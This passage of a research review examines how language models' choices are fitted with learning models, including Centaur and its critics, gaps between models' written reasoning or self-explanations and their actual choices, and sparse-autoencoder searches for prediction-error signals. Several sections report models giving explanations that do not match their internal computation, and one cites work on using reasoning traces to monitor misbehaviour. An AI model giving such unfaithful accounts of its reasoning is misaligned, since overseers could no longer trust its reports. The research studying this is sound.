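The researchers used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs to improve their scores. The programs received the latest moves and payoff, updated an internal state and gave probabilities for the next move. Each program could have up to ten adjustable parameters. AlphaEvolve favored programs that predicted well and were easy to read.

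Wang and colleagues compared the best programs with random play, a learning model from game theory and a recurrent network. The programs beat the game-theory model for all five kinds of player. They did about as well as the network for people and GPT OSS 120B. They did better than the network for the other three, so its score was not a ceiling for those players.

For closer study, the researchers chose the simplest program that predicted almost as well as the best one. The program for Gemini 2.5 Flash had a likelihood of 0.491 per choice, compared with 0.333 for random play. These likelihoods correspond to losses of about 0.71 and 1.10 nats. If the history completely determined Flash's moves, the program would capture about 35 percent of what can be predicted. If the lowest possible loss were 0.65 nats, it would capture about 86 percent. Because every move came from a fresh query, researchers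 could run a sample of the histories many times to learn which figure is closer to the truth.

All the simple programs learned values from payoffs and kept a model of the opponent:

| Player | What the program learns values for | What its opponent model tracks |
|---|---|---|
| People | Each move, given both players' previous moves | How often the opponent plays each move |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash | Each move, given both players' previous moves | What the opponent plays after each of its own moves |
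| GPT-5.1 | Each move, given both players' previous moves | What the opponent plays after each pair of its own moves |
| GPT OSS 120B | Each move | How often the opponent plays each move |

Wang and colleagues say these programs are only hypotheses about mechanisms. But they also conclude that Gemini and GPT-5.1 win more because they maintain more complex models of their opponents.

The bots' design gives a reason to doubt this explanation. Gemini and GPT-5.1 had their clearest advantage over people against two bots that chose each move from their own last move and whether it had won, lost or tied. An opponent model that tracks only the bot's last move can't represent this rule, so it can predict such a bot only while the results stay the same. The table of values can represent the rule, since both players' previous moves determine the result, and the program for people has a table of the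 same size. A player could use the table to learn which reply wins after each combination of previous moves without predicting the bot's next move, much like the reward-as-cue agent in the two-step task. Refitting the programs without their opponent models and having them play whole games against these bots would test the explanation.

Wang and colleagues checked that the programs reproduce the players' win rates, but they gave each program the real record before every move. A program can pass this check and still play badly on its own, as the repetition rule does.

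The search setup also made some components likely. The instructions asked for an expert in game theory and psychology, and the template required a state that the program updates after each round. The language models had no such state, because each query contained only the rules and the full record of the game. A model could have recounted the opponent's moves for each query, so the program's stored tables are best read as a summary of how the model's moves depend on the record.

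That summary is still useful. The program for people predicted the language models' moves worse than the models' own programs did, and the reverse was also true. This is good evidence that people and language models respond differently to the same record. For Gemini and GPT-5.1, however, a program fitted to another model in the group scored at most 0.017 below the best one, so this is only weak evidence that their opponent models differ.

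### Centaur and the ascription fallacy

In *Centaur*, Binz and colleagues trained a language model on people's choices, rather than fitting a simple model to a language model's choices. They started with Llama 3.1 and used more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 experiments. For people left out of the training, Centaur's average penalty was 0.44 nats per choice, compared with 0.58 for the original Llama and 0.56 for cognitive models designed for the tasks. In a two-step task with a new story about magic carpets, the penalty was 0.51 for Centaur and 0.61 for the cognitive model.

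The carpet comparison put the cognitive model at a slight disadvantage because its parameters had been fitted to an earlier experiment about spaceships. A similar model fitted to other people in the carpet study scores 0.59, which removes about a fifth of Centaur's lead. The remaining lead is good evidence that people's choices contain patterns the cognitive model misses.

Binz and colleagues used Centaur to find such patterns in an experiment where people chose between two products rated by four experts. A language model had suggested that people count the positive ratings and let the best expert break ties. This rule had an AIC of 181.7, far worse than Centaur's 72.5. The choices that only Centaur predicted showed that people sometimes followed a better expert against the majority. A new rule, which took a weighted average of the two strategies, reached 71.7. People can read this rule,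 unlike Centaur, but other rules might predict the same choices.

Views differ on what else Centaur's success shows. Binz and colleagues call Centaur a foundation model of human cognition and a step toward a unified theory. The NOMIS Foundation's announcement, *AI that thinks like us*, goes further and presents Centaur as both explaining how people think and reliably predicting what they do.

In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo and colleagues argue that such claims involve an "ascription fallacy", which means taking human-level performance as evidence of human-like mechanisms and then explaining the machine's output with the theory that explains the human's. Centaur was trained to match people's choices, so we should expect a good match whatever mechanism produces it.

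Da Pelo and colleagues also tried to match Centaur's score without training on human choices. They gave five general language models information about the two-step task, and the best, Llama 4 Maverick, scored 0.54 against Centaur's 0.51. The difference was not statistically significant (p ≈ 0.095), but the other four models did significantly worse than Centaur.

This is weak evidence that an untrained model predicts people equally well. A nonsignificant difference doesn't establish equality, and the researchers describe their tests as approximate. They estimated probabilities by repeating each query 150 times at temperature zero, where any variation comes from irregularities in the service. More seriously, the information given to the models included which aliens would give treasure on the current trial, which the human players could not know. Without it, Llama 4 Maverick scored 0.669 and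 GPT-5.1 scored 0.688, close to the 0.693 expected from guessing. The ascription fallacy is still a fallacy even if good scores are rare, because it concerns what follows from a good score.

In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) removed information from Centaur's prompts on the four tasks where it had predicted people best. Centaur still beat the cognitive models on all four tasks without the instructions, and on two when the prompt contained only the person's past choices. It always did best with the full prompt, so it was also using the other information. But on those two tasks, it could outperform a theory of learning without seeing what the person had learned from, perhaps by detecting tendencies to repeat or alternate choices.

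Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur does not really understand the instructions. In their most striking test, they replaced the instructions with an order to answer J every time, and Centaur kept predicting the human choices fairly well. This supports their conclusion less than it seems to, because Centaur was trained to predict what a participant would do next, and the participant in the record did not always press J.

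A harder test is to let Centaur play by itself. Binz and colleagues did this with a slot-machine task that measures exploration, and reported that Centaur earned about as much as people and explored to a similar degree. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* used the same task and found that Centaur did not reproduce people's tendency to explore more when more rounds remain. Binz and colleagues compared the overall distribution of fitted parameters, while the critics looked at how choices changed with the number of rounds remaining, the effect the task was designed to detect.

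Other critics point to human limits that Centaur lacks. O'Grady (2025), in a news report for *Science*, describes objections that Centaur recalls too many digits and responds faster than any person could. *Centaur: A model without a theory* argues that it behaves implausibly under simple experimental changes because it lacks the basic constraints on human cognition. Such failures are direct evidence against a shared mechanism. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) objects that Centaur could become a unified model only of behavior, because it proposes no cognitive mechanisms.

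Binz and colleagues offer two kinds of evidence beyond choices, one of which is response times. People took longer to respond when Centaur's predictions of their choices were less certain, and this uncertainty predicted their response times better than the uncertainty of Llama or the cognitive models did. Da Pelo and colleagues reply that Centaur's uncertainty is calculated from its choice probabilities, so it contains no separate information about the steps Centaur takes.

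The other evidence comes from brain scans, where Centaur's internal activity predicted people's brain activity in the two-step task better than Llama's did. In response, Da Pelo and colleagues showed general language models an example and had them write down activity levels for 14 brain regions. The answers correlated with the human measurements at up to 0.93. But the researchers acknowledge that the models may mostly have copied the typical differences between regions from the example. Binz and colleagues had also used a different measure, so the result shows that high correlations can be easy to get but doesn't establish that Centaur's were.

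Da Pelo and colleagues also scored Centaur against the mechanisms that theories of human learning propose. They gave it no credit for learning from feedback because its weights stay fixed during the task, and none for planning because it has no explicit representation of where each ship goes. They based both judgments on its architecture rather than on measurements of its activity. A network with fixed weights can still learn through changes in its activity, as the one trained by Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues did, and Centaur could represent the ships' routes in a form nobody has looked for yet.

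## What language models say about their own strategies

A language model can also describe how it chooses. The description's value as evidence depends partly on when the model writes it, because only text written before a choice could have helped produce that choice.

Reasoning written before a pick can be part of the computation. Each token the model writes becomes part of the input for the next one, so the model can write down a result and use it later. For example, it could use the delta rule to update its estimate of a machine's value, writing 0.65 after a win and 0.455 after the loss that follows. An explanation written after the pick can't have caused it, though it may affect later picks if it stays in the prompt. A general description of strategy, such as "I favor machines that paid recently", can affect a pick only if the model writes it beforehand and can still read it when choosing.

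### Computing one choice and making another

Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, told Gemma 2 27B, an open Google model, to play a slot-machine game with buttons by following the UCB algorithm. Before each pick, the model had to write out the algorithm and compute a value for every button. In the version it wrote, this value was

average payout + √(2 ln t / n)

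where n is how often the model has pressed that button and t is the total number of presses. A button with no presses has an infinite value, so UCB tries every button once before it repeats any.

The model played 64 games of 50 rounds. The researchers scored "knowing" by computing the true values from the record and counting the written reasoning as correct if it gave the highest value to the right button, even if its numbers were wrong. They scored "doing" by calling a pick optimal if that button had the highest true value, and greedy if it was only the best of the buttons already tried.

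Schmied and colleagues report that 87 percent of the model's written reasoning was correct (89 percent in their appendix), yet 58 percent of its picks were greedy and only 21 percent were optimal. The paper is unclear whether these are shares of all picks or only of those that followed correct reasoning. Either way, when the model reasoned correctly, it made the optimal pick less than a quarter of the time.

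This was mostly one kind of mistake, picking the best button tried so far while at least one button was still untried. Under the scoring rules, a pick could count as greedy only in that situation, because once a player has tried every button, the best one tried so far is the best overall and picking it counts as optimal. While a button was still untried, the model could get the reasoning right just by writing that untried buttons have infinite value, and it could act correctly by pressing one. In a separate test, the researchers made the models try every button first, and Gemma 2 27B then did almost as well as UCB.

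In the sample response that Schmied and colleagues print, the model gives the untried buttons infinite values, but then writes that the green button has the highest value, at about 1.47, and presses green. Its choice follows this conclusion rather than the calculation. Someone who read only the calculation would conclude that the model was running UCB, but a fit to its choices would probably identify a greedy strategy and describe those choices better.

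Smaller models may not get the calculation right either. *PaperGuide* (2026) gave Qwen 2.5-7B a similar test with three options. Its reasoning was correct in 13.7 percent of steps, and it acted on that reasoning 41.6 percent of the time, not far above the 33 percent expected from guessing.

### The right diagnosis and the wrong order

Newer models can also recognize a problem and still respond badly. *STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026) had Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Grok 4.5 manage an importer's stock for 26 simulated weeks. Six hidden conditions, such as port congestion and a supplier's health, affected costs, and the models saw only noisy signs of them. The models had to give a written rationale for each week's order. A separate language model, which could not see the true conditions, recorded which problems the rationales named.

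All four models named between 84 and 88 percent of the problems, usually in the week the problem began. Their costs differed much more. Deb and Krishnan scored each run on a scale where 0 matches the cost of a simple ordering rule that ignores the signs, and 1 matches the cost of a Bayesian planner given the same signs as the model. In one run, the simple rule cost $9,101, the planner $6,932 and Claude Sonnet 5 $8,539. Claude therefore saved $562 of the $2,169 that the planner saved, for a score of 0.26. Average scores ranged from 0.62 for GPT-5.4 to −0.23 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The two lowest-scoring models named problems slightly sooner than the other two.

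The planner also knew the simulation's true probabilities, which the models did not, so we can't attribute the whole shortfall to bad decisions. But all four models had the same information and made about equally good diagnoses, so the large differences between them are good evidence that the problem was how they responded.

Deb and Krishnan also found that, in runs with long-lasting problems, stock ran out in 34 to 43 percent of the weeks when the model had correctly named a problem. This is weaker evidence of a failure to act, because a shortage can result from an order placed weeks earlier. Severe problems are also easier to notice and harder to manage. Across all runs, Claude Sonnet 5 ran out of stock in 34 percent of the problem weeks it diagnosed and 19 percent of those it missed.

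In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 had been out of stock for two weeks and still ordered nothing. It wrote that 104 units were on their way, but those units were stuck behind port congestion that it had identified. Here the rationale does explain the decision, although the reasoning is bad. *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (2026) finds that such gaps between a correct description and a poor choice have several causes, including failing to combine known facts, being distracted by irrelevant cues and choosing the wrong next sub-goal. So even when a model describes its situation correctly, we still need to find out how it gets from that description to a choice.

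### Explaining an answer after giving it

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a case in which a model's explanation did not match its internal steps. Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 without writing out any steps. When asked how it got 95, it described the method taught in school, which is to add 6 and 9, carry the 1 and add the tens.

Inside the network, the researchers found two parallel paths. One estimated the sum at around 92, and the other used the 6 and the 9 to work out that the last digit was 5. Together these gave 95. The researchers also tested the second path on a prompt where the model had to add to predict a year. When they replaced the activity for "6 plus 9" with the activity for "9 plus 9", the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

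Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations people wrote, but had to learn to add "in its head" without such guidance. If so, nothing in training required the model's explanation to match the method it uses to add.

A model explaining its slot-machine picks might write that it kept an estimate for each machine and corrected it after every payout. It might write this because people often describe learning that way, even if its layers did something else. The explanation is therefore weak evidence that the model used the delta rule.

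But the addition case doesn't show that the explanation would be false. It concerns one model and one kind of calculation, and Anthropic warns that its tracing method captures only a fraction of the computation even on short prompts. It also doesn't cover sums that a model works out in writing, where the model may really carry the 1.

### Stated weights and fitted weights

A model may be able to describe how its choices depend on the options even if it can't describe its internal steps. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to choose on behalf of 100 characters, such as one choosing between condos and another between refrigerators. Each character was assigned random weights, from −100 to 100, for five attributes, such as a condo's ceiling height. The training examples showed the characters' choices but never the weights.

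The researchers then fitted a logistic regression to new choices by the models. In separate prompts, they asked each model how heavily it weighted each attribute. The stated and fitted weights correlated at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. The original, untuned models' answers were almost unrelated to the fitted weights (0.10 and −0.01), so common sense can't explain the match. The tuned models also couldn't have inferred the weights from their own choices, because they had no access to those choices when answering.

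After further training on correct reports for other characters, the correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75. The highest correlation reported for people is about 0.80. The extra training also raised the correlations for the models' reports about preferences the researchers had not instilled, from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini.

These results are good evidence that a model can report how its choices depend on the options, but they don't establish that it does so by examining its own workings. Plunkett and colleagues note that fine-tuning on the choices might also have taught the models to give matching reports. The results also don't show that the network multiplies each attribute by a weight and adds up the products. A regression would also assign weights to a model that compared the options one attribute at a time and chose the option that won on more attributes.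 *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) takes up the harder problem of training models to describe their internal mechanisms.

Researchers could run a similar experiment on learning rates. They could fine-tune copies of a model on the choices of delta-rule players with learning rates between 0.1 and 0.9, then ask each copy how much weight it gives the latest payout. They should ask in a fresh prompt, because a model that can see its past picks could infer its strategy from them, as an outside observer would.

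### When the written reasoning does the work

Many newer models write out long reasoning before they choose. If the choice depends on that reasoning, researchers may be able to read the algorithm from it. They can test for this dependence by editing the reasoning to see whether the choice changes.

Suppose a model has so far picked the machine with the higher written value. It has written 0.65 for left and 0.50 for right, and left then pays nothing. With α = 0.3, the delta rule lowers left to 0.455, so the model should switch to right. Suppose the researcher instead changes the written 0.65 to 0.90 before the model continues. If the model applies the delta rule to the written value, it will write 0.63 and stay with left. If it recalculates from the listed payouts, it will write 0.455 and switch. If it writes 0.63 but switches, the written values don't determine its pick.

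This test can distinguish storing a value from rereading the payouts, which choices alone cannot. It would not show how the network calculates 0.7 × 0.90. That multiplication is a basic operation in the written algorithm, but the layers might carry it out in an unfamiliar way, as they did with addition.

In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried simpler edits on gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, in a grid where it had to collect a key to open a door. When they replaced the model's reasoning with part of its reasoning from a different decision, it gave an average probability of 0.60 to 0.67 to the action the inserted reasoning had led to, and 0.13 to 0.17 to its own original action.

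The researchers could also change the model's choice by inserting one sentence saying that its second choice was correct. The model always switched to the second choice when it had given its eventual action a probability below 0.7, and it still switched 62.5 percent of the time when that probability was 0.95 or above. A neutral sentence changed the preferred action in only 9.6 percent of cases. Most edits to the network's activity had little effect, even where the researchers could decode how settled the choice was.

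These experiments are strong evidence that the text affects the action, but weaker evidence that the model follows the written steps, because a sentence that recommends an action may simply work as an instruction. Changing a number in the middle of a calculation would avoid this problem.

Okcu and colleagues also interrupted the model's reasoning at many points and made it choose immediately. Its preferred action typically stopped changing about halfway through the text, and almost always before the model stated a decision, so the second half often made no difference to which action it preferred. The first half seems to have mattered. Over the first tenth of the text, the eventual action had an average probability of only 0.35, compared with 0.25 for guessing among four actions, and the preference changed six times on average before it settled.

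A model's written steps can reflect how it reached its answer on one problem but not on another. When Claude 3.5 Haiku worked out the square root of 0.64, Anthropic found internal activity that matched the steps it wrote. When the model had to find the cosine of a large number, it claimed to have done a calculation, but the researchers found no evidence of one. When given a suggested answer, it sometimes worked backward to find steps that would lead there.

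*Monitoring Monitorability* reports that frontier models' written reasoning is generally, but not perfectly, informative about their behavior, and that longer reasoning is typically more informative. This makes the reasoning useful for detecting misbehavior, but it can show what a model is about to do without showing every step that led to the choice.

Models can also take several steps without writing them down. When asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, Claude 3.5 Haiku represented Texas internally before answering Austin. Replacing the Texas activity with activity for California changed the answer to Sacramento. A slot-machine pick could take even fewer steps, since one attention step can weight past payouts by how recent they are. A model might therefore choose by rereading the payouts while writing that it keeps running estimates, without that account affecting its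 pick.

Researchers can compare a model's choices on the same histories with and without written reasoning. If the choices stay the same, the model doesn't need the text to make them, and the text becomes another behavior to explain. Even then, an editing test could show that the model uses the text when it is there. In the earlier work by Hayes and colleagues, estimating payoffs first changed the choices.

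### When words and fits agree or conflict

Suppose a model writes that it gives the latest payout about 30 percent of the weight, and the fitted learning rate is 0.3. The agreement is evidence about how the model's choices depend on past payouts, but not that it stores values or computes prediction errors, because a player that rereads the record could truthfully write the same thing. Evidence about the steps the model uses to choose would have to come from something like the editing test.

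If a language model's description of its strategy conflicts with the behavioral fit, either could be wrong. Gemma's statement that it was following UCB was wrong about its choices, because a UCB player would have pressed the untried buttons. But a fit can also conflict with a true statement if the right model was not among the candidates. If Claude had written that it mostly repeated its earlier picks in the casinos, the fitted rates of 0.86 and 0.08 would not refute this, because Schubert and colleagues never fitted a repetition rule.

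Researchers could turn that statement into a model, add it to the candidate set and test it on a history where its prediction differs from that of the two-rate rule. For example, they could show Claude a record of picking one machine six times and losing every time, then picking the other once and winning. The two-rate rule values the first machine at 0.30 and the second at 0.93, so it predicts that Claude will choose the second. A player that repeats its most frequent pick would choose the first. If Claude also chose the first, that would be evidence for its explanation, even if Claude had only been imitating how people talk about their habits when it gave that explanation.

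## Value and prediction-error signals inside language models

The delta rule computes a prediction error after each payout, while rereading the record does not, so signs of these errors in a network's activity could help show which one the network uses. Researchers have looked for such signs with a method that neuroscientists developed to study animals.

### From a behavioral fit to an internal signal

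Researchers fit a learning model to the subject's choices, then use it to compute what the value and prediction error should have been on each trial. They look for activity that rises and falls with them. Suppose the fitted learning rate is 0.3, and a machine with a starting value of 0.5 pays 1, 0, 1 and 1. The prediction errors are then 0.50, −0.65, 0.55 and 0.38. A neuron that fires more after the first and third trials and less after the second might represent these errors.

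Neuroscientists have applied this method mostly to the striatum, a brain region that helps select actions. In these studies, the activity of 12 to 40 percent of striatal neurons correlated with the value of an action, according to *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered* (Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein, 2018).

In a language model, researchers can record all the activity, but a single number in the residual stream often helps to represent several unrelated things. They therefore often use a sparse autoencoder, a small additional network that describes the activity as a list of features, most of them zero, and then rebuilds the original numbers from this list. One version minimizes

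|h − h′|² + λ(Σ a_i)²

where h is the original activity, h′ is the reconstruction and a_i is the activity of feature i. The first term favors an accurate reconstruction, and the second favors using few features. Researchers hope that each feature will then stand for one thing, which might be a topic, a place or a prediction error.

A feature that correlates with the prediction error and a probe that successfully decodes it both show that the language model's activity contains related information. To find out whether the model uses that information, researchers have to change the activity and see whether the model's choices change.

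### How well Q-learning fits Llama's choices

In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024) applied this method to Llama 3 70B, an open Meta model with 80 layers. They used a two-step task in which Llama chose left or right to reach an apple or an orange, then chose left or right again to earn points. This variant of the task had no randomness, so the same two moves always led to the same fruit and the same number of points. The experiment had 100 runs of 30 episodes. A random program made the choices in the first seven episodes of each run, and Llama made the rest.

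Demircan and colleagues fitted three models. The first, Q-learning, works like the delta rule at the second move, but the first move never earns points, so its value depends on the value of what follows. If every value starts at zero, the learning rate is 0.1 and the discount factor is 0.99, earning 9 points raises the value of the second move to 0.9. The next time Llama reaches that fruit, the prediction error for the first move is 0.99 × 0.9, or about 0.89, and the value of the first move rises to 0.09. The second model, which they call myopic, counts only immediate points. The third predicts that Llama will repeat whatever it has chosen most often in the same situation.

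The paper gives total scores but not the number of choices. Each run contained 60 choices, 14 of them random, so Llama made 46 choices per run, or 4,600 over 100 runs. Guessing would therefore score 4,600 × ln 2, or 3,188.

| Model | Total penalty (lower is better) | Penalty per choice | Geometric mean probability of the actual choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 2,729 | 0.593 | 0.55 |
| Myopic | 2,864 | 0.623 | 0.54 |
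| Guessing | 3,188 | 0.693 | 0.50 |
| Repetition | 5,745 | 1.249 | 0.29 |

If the fits also covered the random choices, guessing would score 4,159, and the geometric mean for Q-learning would be 0.63.

The difference of 135 between Q-learning and the myopic model is strong evidence that later points influence Llama's first move, but it also implies that Q-learning predicts first moves poorly. If all values start at zero, the myopic model never learns to prefer either first move, so it can only guess. Both models learn the same values for the second moves, so nearly all of the difference should come from the 2,300 first moves. Q-learning therefore improves on guessing by about 0.06 per first move, which gives a geometric mean probability of about 0.53.

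Some of this shortfall may come from randomness in Llama's choices, which the researchers sampled at temperature 1. They could use Llama's token probabilities to compute how well any model could predict these choices, but they don't report that limit.

The repetition model's score of 5,745 is odd, because a repetition rule with an adjustable strength could always match guessing with the strength set to zero. The model apparently had no such parameter, so its failure rules out only a very rigid form of repetition. Demircan and colleagues suggest adding a preference for repetition to Q-learning, because language models tend to repeat themselves.

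They did not fit a planner or a Bayesian learner to these choices. They also left out a simpler strategy: find the highest payout in the record and copy the two moves that led to it. Because there are only four possible paths, the seven random episodes would include the best path in 87 percent of runs. This strategy would do well and take later points into account without computing a prediction error.

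### The feature in layer 34

Demircan and colleagues trained a separate sparse autoencoder for each layer, using activity recorded just before Llama's choices. They included runs in which the points or the routes changed halfway, since such changes should produce large prediction errors. A feature in layer 34 had the strongest correlation with the Q-learning model's prediction error, at 0.58. In the runs they plotted, both the feature and the error jumped when something unexpected happened.

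A correlation of 0.58 means that the two signals share about a third of their variance. The researchers' Q-learning model averages the error over the last four transitions. They picked that number because it fit both the choices and Llama's internal representations well, so the correlation might have been lower if they had used the choices alone to pick it.

Searching many features will also turn up some matches by chance, but these would be too weak to explain such a high correlation. Only a few dozen of each autoencoder's 16,384 features varied, so the search covered a few thousand in all. With 6,000 independent measurements, the best of a few thousand unrelated features would typically reach a correlation of only about 0.05. A much more serious problem is that measurements from successive trials are not independent.

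### Slow changes that look like learning

Values change gradually as a player learns. Neural activity also drifts, for reasons that may be unrelated to the task, and two slowly changing signals often correlate by accident. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein simulated neurons whose firing rates drifted randomly and compared them with values from an unrelated simulated game. The standard analysis classified 42 percent of them as value neurons, when about 10 percent should have passed by chance. It also misclassified 23 percent of real neurons recorded from the auditory cortex of anesthetized rats.

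Doubling the length of the game didn't help. The standard test counts every trial as independent evidence, so accidental matches look more statistically significant in longer recordings.

One proposed permutation test checks whether a neuron's activity correlates more strongly with the values from its own session than with values from other sessions. In recordings from the basal ganglia, which include the striatum, the test reduced the share of apparent value neurons from 32 to 3.6 percent. But in simulations it also detected fewer of the true value neurons, 29 percent compared with 42 percent for the standard analysis.

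Shin, Jang and colleagues (2021), in *Robust and distributed neural representation of action values*, replied with a larger set of recordings from rats and monkeys. They argued that the permutation test can be too strict, because sessions with similar reward schedules produce similar values. Even so, value signals in the rat striatum and several other regions passed it. More recently, *VTA dopamine neuron activity produces spatially organized value representations* reported that stimulating dopamine neurons in mice was enough to create value signals in some striatal neurons. Stricter tests and direct interventions have therefore made the evidence for value signals in the striatum better than it was in 2018.

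Language models have slow signals too. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that features persist beyond the tokens that activate them, and for longer in natural documents than in shuffled text. Accidental matches can also be expected in Llama's game because prediction errors shrink as the player learns. If a machine always pays 1, its estimated value starts at 0 and the learning rate α is 0.3, the first five errors are 1, 0.7, 0.49, 0.34 and 0.24. A feature that fell by the same amount each time would have a correlation of 0.98 with these errors. More runs would not help tell the two apart, since the errors shrink in every run.

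The feature in layer 34 jumped when the points or routes changed. A steady decline can't explain those jumps, so they are good evidence that the feature responds to events in the game. But Demircan and colleagues don't report a permutation test, so we can't tell how much of the 0.58 comes from the course that all the runs share. To find out, they could compare each run's feature activity with the errors from the other 99 runs. They could also generate new runs in which the points change at different times, which would avoid the problem that Shin and colleagues raised.

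### Features that track a different variable

A signal can also respond to the game and still represent something other than the fitted variable. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein simulated a player that learns without values. It keeps a single preference W, picks left with probability P = 1/(1 + exp(−W)), and after each outcome updates

W ← W + α(2r − 1)(a − P)

where a is 1 if it picked left and 0 otherwise. If W starts at zero and α = 0.17, a win on the left raises W to 0.085 and P to 0.52. A researcher can still fit the delta rule to this player's choices and compute a value for each machine. When the researchers simulated neurons that tracked P, the standard analysis classified 38 percent of them as representing the value of one of the two actions.

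This problem is unavoidable in a language model because the network can't answer without computing the probability of "left". Some of its late activity will therefore correlate with the difference between the fitted values, whichever algorithm it uses.

Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein suggest also testing for the sum of the two values. The covariance between the sum and the difference is

Cov(V_left + V_right, V_left − V_right) = Var(V_left) − Var(V_right)

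which is zero if both values vary equally. A signal for the probability of choosing left should then correlate only with the difference, while a signal for the value of left should correlate with both. In simulations with randomly mixed reward probabilities, 32 percent of value neurons passed both tests, compared with 5 percent of neurons that tracked the choice probability. Real neurons may not divide so neatly. Shin and colleagues found that signals for the value of an action, the difference and the sum were mixed together in most of the regions they studied.

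A signal that looks like a prediction error may also reflect something else, such as the size of the payout or how surprising it is in either direction. Researchers could separate these by giving Llama a payout of 6 points once when it should expect 9 and once when it should expect 3. The payout and the size of the surprise are the same in both cases, but the prediction error is −3 in the first and +3 in the second.

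Internal features may also help researchers find rival models they had not considered. In *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models*, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026) used groups of features to revise the standard model of people's choices in the two-step task. The revision improved the model's AIC on new data from 268.8 to 262.5.

### What switching off the feature can establish

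Demircan and colleagues also tested whether Llama's choices depend on the feature. Before each choice, they set the feature to zero in the autoencoder's reconstruction of layer 34's activity, then replaced the original activity with that reconstruction. Llama earned significantly fewer points, and its choices fit Q-learning less well. As a control, they zeroed the layer 34 feature least correlated with the prediction error, and this did not make the choices fit Q-learning less well.

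The control makes it unlikely that an inaccurate reconstruction caused the damage, since both conditions used one. It also shows that Llama can lose some features without harm. But the feature with the lowest correlation may rarely be active or have little effect. A stricter control would be an equally active feature that follows the payouts or the episode number instead of the error.

The drop in fit is also hard to interpret, because any damage that makes Llama choose more randomly will make its choices fit Q-learning, a planner and the copying player all less well. The intervention therefore supports the claim that the feature matters for the task, but it doesn't show that the feature matters because it represents prediction errors.

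In another intervention, Demircan and colleagues changed the feature's activity in the opposite direction, and features in later layers then correlated less with Q-learning's values and errors. The published version describes this as scaling the activity by −10, a factor taken from earlier work on steering. The autoencoder never produces negative feature activity, so this puts the network into a state it would not normally reach. The correlations may have weakened because the intervention disrupted the network in general.

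A prediction error should change a value in a specific direction and by a specific amount. Suppose Llama assigns a move a value of 6 and earns 9 points. The error is 3, so with a learning rate of α = 0.1, the value should rise to 6.3. A researcher could replace the feature's activity with its activity from a run where the error was −3. If the feature carries the error, the value should fall to 5.7 and Llama should become less likely to repeat the move, even though the prompt still lists 9 points. If Llama instead chooses directly from the listed payouts, the replacement should not have this effect.

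### The grid and graph tasks

Demircan and colleagues found similar features in two other tasks. In the first, Llama read the moves and rewards of Q-learning agents navigating a 5 × 5 grid and predicted the agents' next moves. It predicted better when the rewards were correct than when they were random, so it was not just continuing a pattern of moves. Some features correlated at 0.75 or more with the agents' prediction errors, and switching off four of them reduced Llama's accuracy much more than the control lesions did.

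The researchers also computed the values that an agent would learn from random rewards, and these correlated less with Llama's features. This comparison protects against accidental matches better than anything in the two-step analysis. But the histories came from real Q-learning agents, so Llama could have represented their values because this helped it predict the agents, without using Q-learning to make its own choices. Values on a grid also depend heavily on distance from the goal, so distance could explain some of the correlation.

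The second task had no rewards. Llama read words produced by a random walk on a graph of 15 nodes in three communities, and predicted the next word. Each node had four neighbors, so the best possible accuracy was 25 percent, and Llama reached 24.3 percent. The researchers compared its features with two tables. One lists the probability of stepping from each node to each other node. The other, the successor representation, lists how often the walk is expected to visit each node in the future, with later visits counting less. A learner can build the second table with prediction errors like those of Q-learning.

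Llama's features correlated more strongly with the successor representation than with the one-step table (a maximum of 0.62 versus 0.49). They also correlated much more strongly with the successor representation's prediction errors than with a measure of surprise based on the one-step table (0.60 versus 0.18). Switching off one feature in layer 64 lowered Llama's accuracy to 18.9 percent.

These results are reasonable evidence that Llama represents more of the graph than it needs for the next word. They are weaker evidence about how it learns the graph, because a player that counts transitions can also compute the successor representation. If T is the one-step table, the successor representation is

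M = I + γT + γ²T² + γ³T³ + …

where I counts the current visit and γ sets how much later visits matter. The comparison needed a rival that counts transitions and then looks several steps ahead. Such a player would end up with nearly the same table as one that learns from prediction errors.

Another graph experiment also suggests caution about sparse autoencoders. *Priors in Time* (2025) reports that the autoencoders' features only partly captured the shape of a graph that a language model had learned from its prompt, and that editing those features did not change the model's predictions as the graph implied. A different method, which separates out the part of the model's activity that can be predicted from earlier tokens, produced the expected change for four of the nine nodes.

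### Value neurons in mathematical reasoning

In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) looked for value signals in language models as they solve problems. They define value as the probability that the model will reach the correct answer. They trained a probe to predict success from the activity in one layer, then removed the inputs it relied on least. The probe predicted success about as well with fewer than 1 percent of the neurons, which they call value neurons. They also identified "dopamine neurons", which predict how much each paragraph of a solution raises or lowers the chance of success.

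When Xu and colleagues set the top 1 percent of value neurons in a single early layer to zero, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's accuracy on math problems fell from 75.2 percent to an average of 20.3 percent. Removing the same number of random neurons left it at 74.6 percent. They also removed neurons that other methods had marked as important, and the most damaging of these controls reduced average accuracy to 65.8 percent. These controls are much stronger than removing the feature with the lowest correlation.

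The researchers still call their causal evidence preliminary, partly because the value neurons may overlap with neurons whose activity is unusually large. Zeroing those could do a lot of damage whatever they represent. The researchers point out that the model's recall of facts hardly changed, which suggests that the neurons have a specific role in reasoning. But math solutions are also much longer than factual answers, so the same damage could affect them more. If it caused a fatal mistake at 0.5 percent of tokens, it would ruin 78 percent of 300-token solutions but only 2 percent of five-token answers.

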